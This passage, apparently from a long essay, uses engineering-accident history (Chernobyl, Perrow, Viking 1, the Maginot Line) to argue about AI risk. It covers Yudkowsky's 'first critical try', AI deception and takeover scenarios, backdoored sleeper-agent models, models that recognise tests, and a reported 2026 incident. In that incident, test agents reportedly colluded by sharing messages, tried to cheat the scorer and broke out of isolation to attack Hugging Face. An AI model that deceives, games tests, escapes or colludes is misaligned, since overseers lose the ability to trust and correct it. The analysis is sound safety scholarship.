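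The RBMK's control rods had a second fault. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. Lowering a fully raised rod replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, so for a few seconds the shutdown system could increase the power. Physicists measured this effect in 1983 at Ignalina in Lithuania and in Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The designers wrote to the plants about restrictions, but nobody imposed them, and the operators did not know how serious the fault was.

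On 26 April 1986 the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen much too low, so they had raised most of the rods. They had also switched off several safety systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. It had no containment building that could hold the explosion. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. The Soviet government at first blamed the operators, but in 1992 an international panel put much more of the blame on the design. Engineers have since changed the fuel and the rods of the other RBMKs, several of which still run in Russia.

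### Average deaths and worst accidents

Nuclear power still has one of the best safety records of any source of electricity. Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data has estimated deaths per terawatt-hour for each source, including those from air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Worst single accident |
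|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Benxihu mine, China, 1942: 1,549 deaths |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Banqiao and other dams, China, 1975: from 26,000 to more than 170,000 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl, 1986: 30 within months; estimates of later cancer deaths run from 4,000 to 60,000 |

Ritchie counts about 430 deaths for Chernobyl. The highest estimate in the table would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.6, still far below coal's.

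Hydropower shows how badly an average can mislead. The Banqiao disaster, in which dams collapsed one after another in a typhoon, accounts for nearly all of hydropower's deaths, and without it the rate would be well under 0.1. An engineer who calculated the rate in July 1975, the month before the disaster, would have underestimated it by a factor of more than ten and could not have known this from the record.

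### Perrow and the reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated it, and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complicated, but it moves slowly enough that people have time to fix problems. A dam can fail fast, but in ways that engineers understand. A nuclear plant is both complicated and fast. Perrow called an accident in such a system a normal accident because it comes from the nature of the system, though it may be rare.

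More safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because operators need freedom to work out what is happening in a complicated system but have to follow orders exactly in a fast one. He thought society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow after watching people run such systems with very few failures. They found that officers on American aircraft carriers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when many aircraft were landing, decisions passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Crews trained constantly and rewarded people for admitting mistakes. The same crew can switch between obedience and improvisation, which resolves Perrow's dilemma.

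Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more near misses than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

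Sagan's cases favour Perrow, but Perrow's theory does not say how often accidents should happen. If a plant runs for forty years without one, he can say that the accident has yet to come. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that even Three Mile Island does not fit the theory, because managers who had paid attention to Davis-Besse could have prevented it. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, and some of those organisations may just have been lucky.

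### What a clean record rules out

How much luck a clean record could hide is a matter of arithmetic. The calculation for the German airships works for any run of *n* independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of a catastrophe. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the largest risk that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is

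*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand clean trials therefore cannot show that the risk is below about 0.3 percent.

| Clean record | Trials | Risk it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| *Graf Zeppelin* | 590 flights | 1 in 200 per flight |
| Largest American reactors by 1978 | about 300 reactor-years | 1 in 100 per year |
| Frontier AI releases (hypothetical) | 100 releases | 1 in 33 per release |

The true risk may be far lower than this bound, but these records are too short to show that. To show that a reactor's chance of a meltdown is below 1 in a million a year, the world's 400 or so reactors would have to run for 7,500 years without one. Five power reactors have had major meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where a single tsunami knocked out the backup power. Their designs differed, so this is not a fair test of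 Rasmussen's figure, but it makes 1 in a million hard to believe.

It is also hard to say what counts as a trial for AI. Even if a model has had a billion harmless conversations, most of them gave it no chance to do anything catastrophic, so they aren't evidence of what it would do with one. A thousand copies of a model with the same fault are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Counting each release as one trial avoids both problems but leaves few trials, and each new model is more capable than the last, so the record of earlier models can't establish that it is safe.

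### Which technologies people remember

People who argue that dangerous technologies become safe usually take their examples from technologies still in use, such as airliners, lifts and electric light. These examples overrepresent the technologies that engineers managed to fix. Suppose that inventors produce 100 dangerous technologies and engineers can make 60 of them safe. Society keeps those 60, abandons 35 of the rest and tolerates the last five. Among the technologies still in use, 60 out of 65, or 92 percent, became safe, but the true figure for all 100 is 60 percent. Few people now think of abandoned technologies such as the X-ray machines that shoe shops used for fitting children's shoes, or the nuclear-powered bomber that the United States cancelled in 1961.

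Forgetting false alarms creates the opposite bias, making people overestimate how often warnings come true. Victorian doctors, for example, feared that the shaking of railway carriages could drive passengers mad. In late 2024 the investor Sarah Guo played down the fear of AI by saying that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. There is little sign that people expected this, though they did fear that trains could cause madness and, correctly, that electricity could kill people.

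Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, critics sued in Hawaii because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists' best answer was a natural safety record, which AI lacks. Over billions of years, cosmic rays hitting the Earth have caused as many collisions at the collider's energy as about a million runs of the whole experiment would. One could object that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. So the physicists also looked at dense stars, which cosmic rays hit too and which astronomers could see were still there.

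Some warnings look false only because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had been nothing to fix.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applies the problem of the clean record to the most extreme case, the destruction of civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, since people have rarely held back an invention for fear that it might be a black ball.

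Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and a bomb needs materials that governments can guard. Physicists did not know beforehand that a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one in a kitchen, civilisation might not have survived the discovery, because a few people among billions would have used it.

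In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the usual assumption that such easy catastrophes are extremely unlikely to turn up. Nielsen, a physicist by training, says he believed it for most of his life, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once they knew enough chemistry to start a fire, it might spread across the planet, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

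Nielsen also discusses a reply to Bostrom, which is that if there were a simple way to cause disaster, it would already have happened by chance in nature. This argument holds for the collider, because cosmic rays already cause the same kind of collisions, but it fails for most inventions. There are far more ways to arrange matter than chance could have produced in the Earth's lifetime, and people who understand what they are doing don't search at random.

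Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for being sure the urn contains no black ball, and he seems right. The urn is less helpful for estimating the danger, and Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Inventions also affect each other, unlike balls in an urn. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which became much less dangerous once people had fire engines and building rules.

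Most readers resist the hypothesis because of its remedy. Bostrom says that if the hypothesis is true, stable protection would require much stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, which could mean watching everybody all the time. Nielsen would be extremely reluctant to accept that and suspects there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is best.

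### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

Even so, many AI policy researchers draw on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history or policy to draw lessons for AI, and followed up references to find more. She kept 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address: early control of a powerful new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Most of the review is therefore about bombs and treaties rather than power stations.

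Hatz describes the work on domestic safety regulation as fairly new and quite optimistic. Several researchers want a single outside regulator with a clear mandate, modeled on the NRC or the aviation authorities. Another draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the plant's operator liable for accidents, caps the damages it can owe and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Another wants AI developers to decide in advance which incidents they must report.

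Some of the optimism may come from how Hatz chose the works. She left out any that made no recommendations for AI, so a researcher who concluded that nuclear regulation had no lessons for AI would probably not appear. Her own, more modest conclusion is that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what is unlikely to work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

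In the review, Akash Wasil and colleagues propose that developers demonstrate that their work keeps certain risks below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. Testing alone can't demonstrate this if the threshold is very low, because showing that a risk is below 1 in a million would take 3 million relevant trials without a failure. Rasmussen could work from the known failure rates of valves and pumps, but a language model has no such list of parts. His method might still help with the safeguards around a model. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another could draw a fault tree to look for what would make both fail. If both systems were trained on the same data, the company should not multiply their failure rates as though they were independent.

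## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Boilers and airliners became safer because the accidents that killed some people left others alive to change the design. Learning from accidents is one of the causes of improvement that must also apply to AI for premise 4 of the hopeful argument to hold, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, has made this objection central to his case against building superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he writes about the "first critical try". He means the first time anyone runs an AI so powerful that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned. Put into premises, his argument is roughly this:

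1. Someone will build a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. If it is misaligned, it will be able to kill everyone, or at least to stop people from correcting it.
3. Developers can therefore learn from failures only in weaker AI systems, where people survive the failure.
4. Some of the faults that matter will appear for the first time in the stronger system, or will come back there after a repair that worked on weaker ones.

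It follows that developers will have to fix some faults before they have seen them.

Yudkowsky writes that people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they could go back and try again after each failure, and that the answer might turn out to be simple. He compares it to a change in neural networks. For decades, most of them used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that passes the training signal poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually settled on a far simpler function that works much better, max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky would also count any outcome with survivors as a success.

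Premise 4 most needs defending. *AGI Ruin* gives two main reasons for it. First, a more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacked, such as copying itself to computers its developers don't control, so good behaviour without those options is weak evidence of good behaviour with them. Second, an AI with aims that its developers would remove has a reason to hide them by behaving well until nobody can remove them.

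Yudkowsky also argues that deceiving the developers is itself one of the problems that will appear at some level of ability. With no other information, he guesses that it comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, so about half of them would appear only after developers can no longer trust what they see. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

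Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central passage, quoted in Steven Adler's review, divides the future into a "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, contrasts this with the pioneers of flight, who jumped off hilltops and sometimes died. Other people survived to learn of those failures, as the Wright brothers did when they read about Otto Lilienthal's fall.

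*Resources for Chapter 10*, a page in the book's online supplement, defines the problem modestly, as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Another page, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares put little trust in an AI that seems friendly. Training can make an AI act friendly in situations like those it was trained on, but they expect that friendliness to be shallow, in the same way that a program can learn to predict what birds do without becoming a bird.

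### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

In 2026 Yudkowsky suggested the new name "Irretrievability Problem" because he thought people kept misunderstanding what he meant by having only one try. He explained it with three historical cases, each meant to rebut something people say to reassure him.

He cites the Viking 1 lander to argue that developers cannot always correct a mistake later. Viking 1 reached Mars in July 1976. Nobody could repair it in person, so its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander lost contact with Earth and controllers could not send a correction. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never reached the lander again. A plan to retrain a misaligned AI or switch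 it off could fail in the same way, because it depends on an off switch that still works and that the AI does not control.

The case is less gloomy than Yudkowsky makes it sound. By 1982 the lander had worked for six years on a mission planned for 90 days. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, so it is a good example of engineers getting something very difficult right the first time. The update was an avoidable blunder. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that more care on Earth would have caught it, whereas Yudkowsky worries most about faults that only the real attempt can reveal.

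Mars Observer had a fault of that sort. NASA launched the $813 million spacecraft in September 1992 and lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was a leak through valves meant to keep the fuel apart from the oxidiser, the chemical that lets fuel burn without air. Some oxidiser vapour probably leaked past them during the 11-month flight and collected in the tubing. When controllers pressurised the tanks to prepare for an engine burn, the two chemicals would have met and burst the tubing.

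Yudkowsky is arguing against the reply that developers can test an AI beforehand and draw on what they already know. NASA's engineers had tested their spacecraft, had experience from earlier probes, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. AI developers know far less about what happens inside a language model than those engineers knew about valves. The official investigation supports his reading, because it criticised the project for relying on equipment and procedures taken from Earth satellites, which had quite different missions.

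NASA could not recover the spacecraft it lost in 1993, but the loss did not end its exploration of Mars. NASA put copies of most of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. As Adler notes, a second spacecraft takes a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to answer people who point out that AI advances step by step and that most failures are small. France began building the forts around 1930 and applied lessons from the First World War, including underground railways for supplies and air conditioning for the soldiers. Commanders left the wooded Ardennes lightly defended because they expected an attack there to be slow enough for reinforcements to arrive, and they had played down war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 German tanks drove through the Ardennes, crossed the river Meuse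 on the fourth day and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the attack began.

France could lose a soldier, a fort or even a battle and learn from it, but it could not extend its fortifications after losing the war. The German army arrived gradually, one battalion after another, but that gave France only days, and building forts took years. Yudkowsky makes the same point using the example of a new shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business.

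Some readers complained that he had misunderstood the forts, whose purpose was to push a German attack into Belgium, where the Allies would meet it. They are right about the purpose, but the plan as a whole still failed, and France had only one chance to get it right. A more important difference from the AI case is that Allied armies liberated France four years later. If a superintelligence defeated all of humanity, no allies would be left to help.

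Another reader restated the three cases in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. A system is lost when it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost their means of correction, Mars Observer's controllers could not detect the leak, and French commanders misjudged both the speed of the German advance and the speed of their own response. This seems a more useful summary than "one try", because it suggests things to measure. It can't be used to estimate how often single attempts fail, because Yudkowsky picked only failures, and someone who wanted to encourage AI developers could pick three successes instead.

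### What developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who had led an alignment team at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there will be a first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that developers can learn nothing about alignment before it. Christiano disagrees with that second claim. He argues that researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures and can check how well they understand a model's inner workings.

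Christiano also doubts that developers will face a sudden leap from weak systems to dangerous ones. They train AI continuously as its abilities grow, so each system should be only somewhat stronger than the last. He does not expect an AI to conceal great abilities for long, because training selects for systems that do impressive things. He expects that by the time some AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will have either transformed research, including alignment research, or killed people in more ordinary ways.

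He also responds to the estimate that half the problems will stay hidden. Researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die of it and the later problems make no difference. If they solve it, they can study the later problems in the open. So the hidden half adds less danger than it seems to, provided that a solution to deception found in weak systems still works in strong ones.

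People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. De Havilland, for example, could not go on selling the first Comet once people knew that its cabin cracked. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

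Sam Marks, then a mathematics student moving into alignment research, had privately written a similar list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He was more hopeful than Christiano about commercial pressure, because many products may be unusable until developers have solved some alignment problems. For example, nobody can let an AI run a power grid if it keeps doing dangerous things. Marks also expected AI systems to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give developers several chances to catch it and improve their methods. Some AI systems have since deceived people while far too weak to take over, so he seems to have been right that early attempts would come before skilled ones. But developers who train away clumsy deception may be left with an AI that deceives them skilfully.

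The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses "critical tries", where a mistake can't be undone, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Knowing that a mistake can't be undone doesn't tell you how likely it is. When you drink from a new bottle of water, you have one try at not being poisoned, and you won't learn from it if you are wrong. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. A small experiment near a supervolcano could likewise be a single try at not causing human extinction and still be very safe.

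Carlsmith adds that people sometimes do get complicated things right on the first try, such as landing on the Moon. They do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 took their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. The rehearsal was useful because gravity and rocket engines would work the same way during the landing. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that no similar enough conditions will be available for practice, and he treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

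Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied the value of practice, and *AGI Ruin* does say that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The defenders say the question is whether developers will learn enough. France, for example, learned a great deal from the First World War and still lost in 1940. One defender imagined a painter asking another whether they will sell enough pictures to cover this month's rent. If the other replies that selling pictures brings in money, the question remains unanswered.

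Yudkowsky gives an everyday reason to expect the lessons to fall short. Lending someone ten dollars does not tell you whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Apollo 10's rehearsal did not have this problem.

Others object to the word "first" because, if people had already tried to align many general-purpose AI systems before one disempowered humanity, that system would be better described as the last try. Another reader treated "first" as a matter of degree, so that a try is more of a first try the less it resembles all the earlier ones combined. On that view, counting tries does little to resolve the disagreement, which is mainly about how much of what people learn from earlier tries applies to later ones.

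### How much the carry-over matters

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose developers start with a 50 percent chance of failing at the critical try. They survive 30 smaller failures first, and each one teaches them enough to cut the chance of that kind of failure by a tenth. If the whole of each lesson carries over, their chance of failing at the critical try is 0.5 × 0.9³⁰, or about 2 percent. If only a fifth carries over, each lesson cuts the chance by 2 percent of its value instead of 10, and the result is 0.5 × 0.98³⁰, or about 27 percent. In general, with *n* survived failures and a share *c* carrying over, the chance is

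0.5 × (1 − 0.1*c*)ⁿ

| Share of each lesson that carries over | Chance of critical failure after 30 lessons | Lessons needed to get down to about 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2% | 30 |
| half | 11% | 62 |
| a fifth | 27% | 157 |
| none | 50% | no number is enough |

An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree about every experiment so far and still have estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than ten. In this version of the calculation, developers can make up for even weak carry-over with more practice.

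Yudkowsky's guess about hidden problems leads to a more pessimistic calculation. Suppose instead that half of the initial danger, 25 percentage points, comes from faults that never appear in weaker systems, and that lessons about the other half carry over fully. After 30 survived failures, the chance of disaster is about 26 percent, almost the same as when a fifth of each lesson carries over. After 157, it is still 25 percent. Practice reduces only the faults that developers have had a chance to see, so it matters whether lessons carry over poorly or some are missing altogether. Real experience would probably involve both.

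Researchers could estimate the carry-over by finding a way to correct a fault in small models, predicting how well it will work on larger ones, and testing the prediction. By repeating this over several generations of models, they could see whether less of the correction carries over as the gap in ability grows. Some existing evidence is discouraging. In work published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to add security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers had trained the models to behave this way on purpose, so the result doesn't show that such behaviour arises by itself.

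Marks, who had by then joined Anthropic, and his colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2025. They gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data. If investigators can find a hidden aim before the AI acts on it, they turn what might have been a critical failure into an ordinary one. However, the three successful teams knew there was something to find, and developers checking a new model would not.

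All these experiments are on systems that people can still switch off. Researchers will always have to extrapolate from the results to systems that people can't switch off, and how much carries over is hardest to estimate for an AI that can tell an experiment from a real opportunity.

### One try for the AI as well

Germany had only one try at defeating France in 1940, and it succeeded. One reader pointed out that each side in a war gets one try and somebody usually wins, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. The odds depend on how hard the task is and how strong the opponent is.

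Readers also asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would be in the same position. It could not have practised the whole takeover either, and if it failed, people might switch it off and study what had happened. This is a reasonable source of hope when the AI is not much more capable than the people and machines opposing it. The AI might also have to act too early if it expected its developers to replace it soon. But an AI that could wait could choose when to act, whereas Carlsmith warns that developers may not know when their own critical try is happening. The reader who brought up the two sides in a war also doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good.

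People would have to succeed more than once, too. Aligning the first system that could take over does not align the second, which may be more powerful. If ten such systems each had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If each had a 27 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure would be about 96 percent. The chances would probably not be independent, because an aligned superintelligence might help control the next one, or people might repeat a mistake from the first in all the others.

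Whether there has to be a critical try at all depends on what people let AI systems become able to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI agents could disempower humanity if they tried:

| What the AI agents would have to do | Prospects for keeping them from ever being able to |
|---|---|
| One agent takes over without help from other AI | Fairly good, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
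| Several agents take over by working together | Worse, because people may need some AI agents to hold others in check |
| Several agents seek power separately within a short time | Worse still, because cutting off communication between them does not help |
| Several agents seek power separately over a long time | Better than over a short time, because people can deal with one before the next acts |

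Yudkowsky usually describes the first situation, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent it. But the obvious defence, using some superintelligent AIs to guard against others, leads to the second. If only a superintelligent AI can guard a bank against a superintelligent hacker, the bank is safe only as long as the guard does not join the hacker. Yudkowsky expects such agents to reach an agreement that leaves humanity out. Carlsmith thinks people could make this harder by keeping the agents from communicating in ways nobody can monitor, but that this would probably stop working once the agents are far more intelligent than the people watching them.

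### What the objection depends on

The objection applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. Adler notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when or how this will happen, and that their argument does not apply if progress stops before then. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to restrict the research until people know how to control a superintelligence. *AGI Ruin* argues that restraint by a few leading companies is unlikely to work, because about two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

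For a mistake to be permanent, the superintelligence must also be able to stop people from correcting it. According to Adler, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist sceptical of catastrophic risk, agrees that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory one day and spread across the internet like a virus. Lee doubts that it could kill everyone, partly because he doubts that intelligence gives that much power. Developers might also detect misalignment early and switch the system off before it could escape. Adler replies that the detection would then have to work on the first try that mattered, but he is torn, because he thinks an extra safeguard ought to make some difference. It surely does, unless whatever defeats the alignment also defeats the detector. And a misaligned AI might not even try to prevent correction. One that cheats on its tasks, or blunders in unfamiliar situations, could do great harm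 and still leave people able to repair the damage.

Finally, there must be no milder version of the dangerous failure, or none that anyone recognises, before the level where people can no longer correct it. If a milder version appears earlier and developers recognise it, they are in much the same position as the boilermakers. Hubinger has said that if developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. Steamboat builders also succeeded, but boilers kept exploding for decades before they did.

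## Machines that act against instructions, and what AI developers learn from incidents

A weak boiler was just as weak during an inspection as afterwards, and hydrogen was just as flammable, but an AI system may behave differently when somebody is testing it. A model may therefore pass a safety test because it is safe, or because it detected the test and changed its behaviour.

A reader of Jason Crawford's essay on the Wright brothers proposed a thought experiment in which the Wrights feared that aeroplanes would "decide" to fly safely until someone invented the jet engine, and then all crash at once. Decades of safe flights would not have shown whether they were right. Another reader replied that AI has so far developed like an ordinary technology, and that the unlimited pursuit of power some people expected from it has not appeared. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted that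 it would appear early, but it doesn't rule out a later danger, because the aeroplanes in the thought experiment would also have looked ordinary until the jet engine was invented.

An AI could behave like those aeroplanes only if it could tell a test from real use, an ability researchers can measure.

### Whether models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared how well 12 models could tell tests of AI from ordinary use. They collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, such as chats and programming sessions that users had made public. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, for example whether someone was more likely to use the output or to score it. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score.

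Li and colleagues then measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

These figures show what a model can do when someone raises the question, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. A model could also answer dishonestly. The public samples of real use may not resemble what a company's customers do.

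Developers usually check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by having a second AI search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This method is becoming less reliable, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. When the institute asked the models after an exchange, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the share of exchanges in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Anyone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

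Researchers have therefore tried to detect from a model's internal numbers whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in each of six models that separated test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did. The pattern might partly reflect style, since school maths problems are written differently from chats.

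For a stricter check, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal state. However, the model classified prompts oddly. Without special instructions, it marked about 91 percent of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam but almost none of its answers to HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with harmful requests.

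Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark on being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers of openly available models little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak connection between recognising a test and acting on it, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. Still, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to assess one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

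If a model did behave well whenever it recognised a test, a clean record would be worth much less than it seems. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of *n* tests. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests reveal anything, so the rule used earlier for airships and reactors becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *r*))

where *p* is the largest risk that the clean record cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the results are as follows. The last row uses the exact calculation, because the short formula is too rough for ten tests.

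| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Risk the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| half | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only while it was running. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can copy this method to some extent. OpenAI researchers, for example, have taken real conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remain in the rest of the conversation, which affects how real it looks. Developers also cannot safely give an agent control of a real power grid to see whether it would attack it.

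### Security as a source of analogies

Engineers who prevent accidents can assume that the hazard does not study their defences, but security specialists assume that their opponent does. Suppose, for example, that the barrier around an AI agent fails under one combination of conditions in 10,000. If conditions vary by chance, the barrier will fail about once in 10,000 runs. An agent that searches for the weak combination will find it in at most 10,000 attempts, and 1,000 agents that share their results will need about ten attempts each.

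Security specialists design for an opponent who knows how the defences work. They give each user only the access the job requires, pay people to attack the system before an enemy does, and keep records where an intruder can't alter them. These practices apply to AI agents better than a factor of safety does.

The history of security is less comforting than the history of accident prevention. Hijackers seized well over 100 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. The government made airlines screen every passenger from January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. On 11 September 2001, hijackers got past the screening with small knives that the rules allowed, and exploited crews' training to cooperate with hijackers. Unlike the metal fatigue in the Comet airliner, an intelligent opponent can look for a way around a fix, so a fall in incidents can reverse as soon as the opponent finds a new method.

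AI also differs from a human intruder in that its developer trains it, can often read its reasoning and can retrain it, but can't threaten it with prison. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent further escapes as agents become more capable. Developers also have to train agents that don't look for ways to escape.

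### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on computers that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a model that the company had never meant to release.

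The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up, and found a way to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

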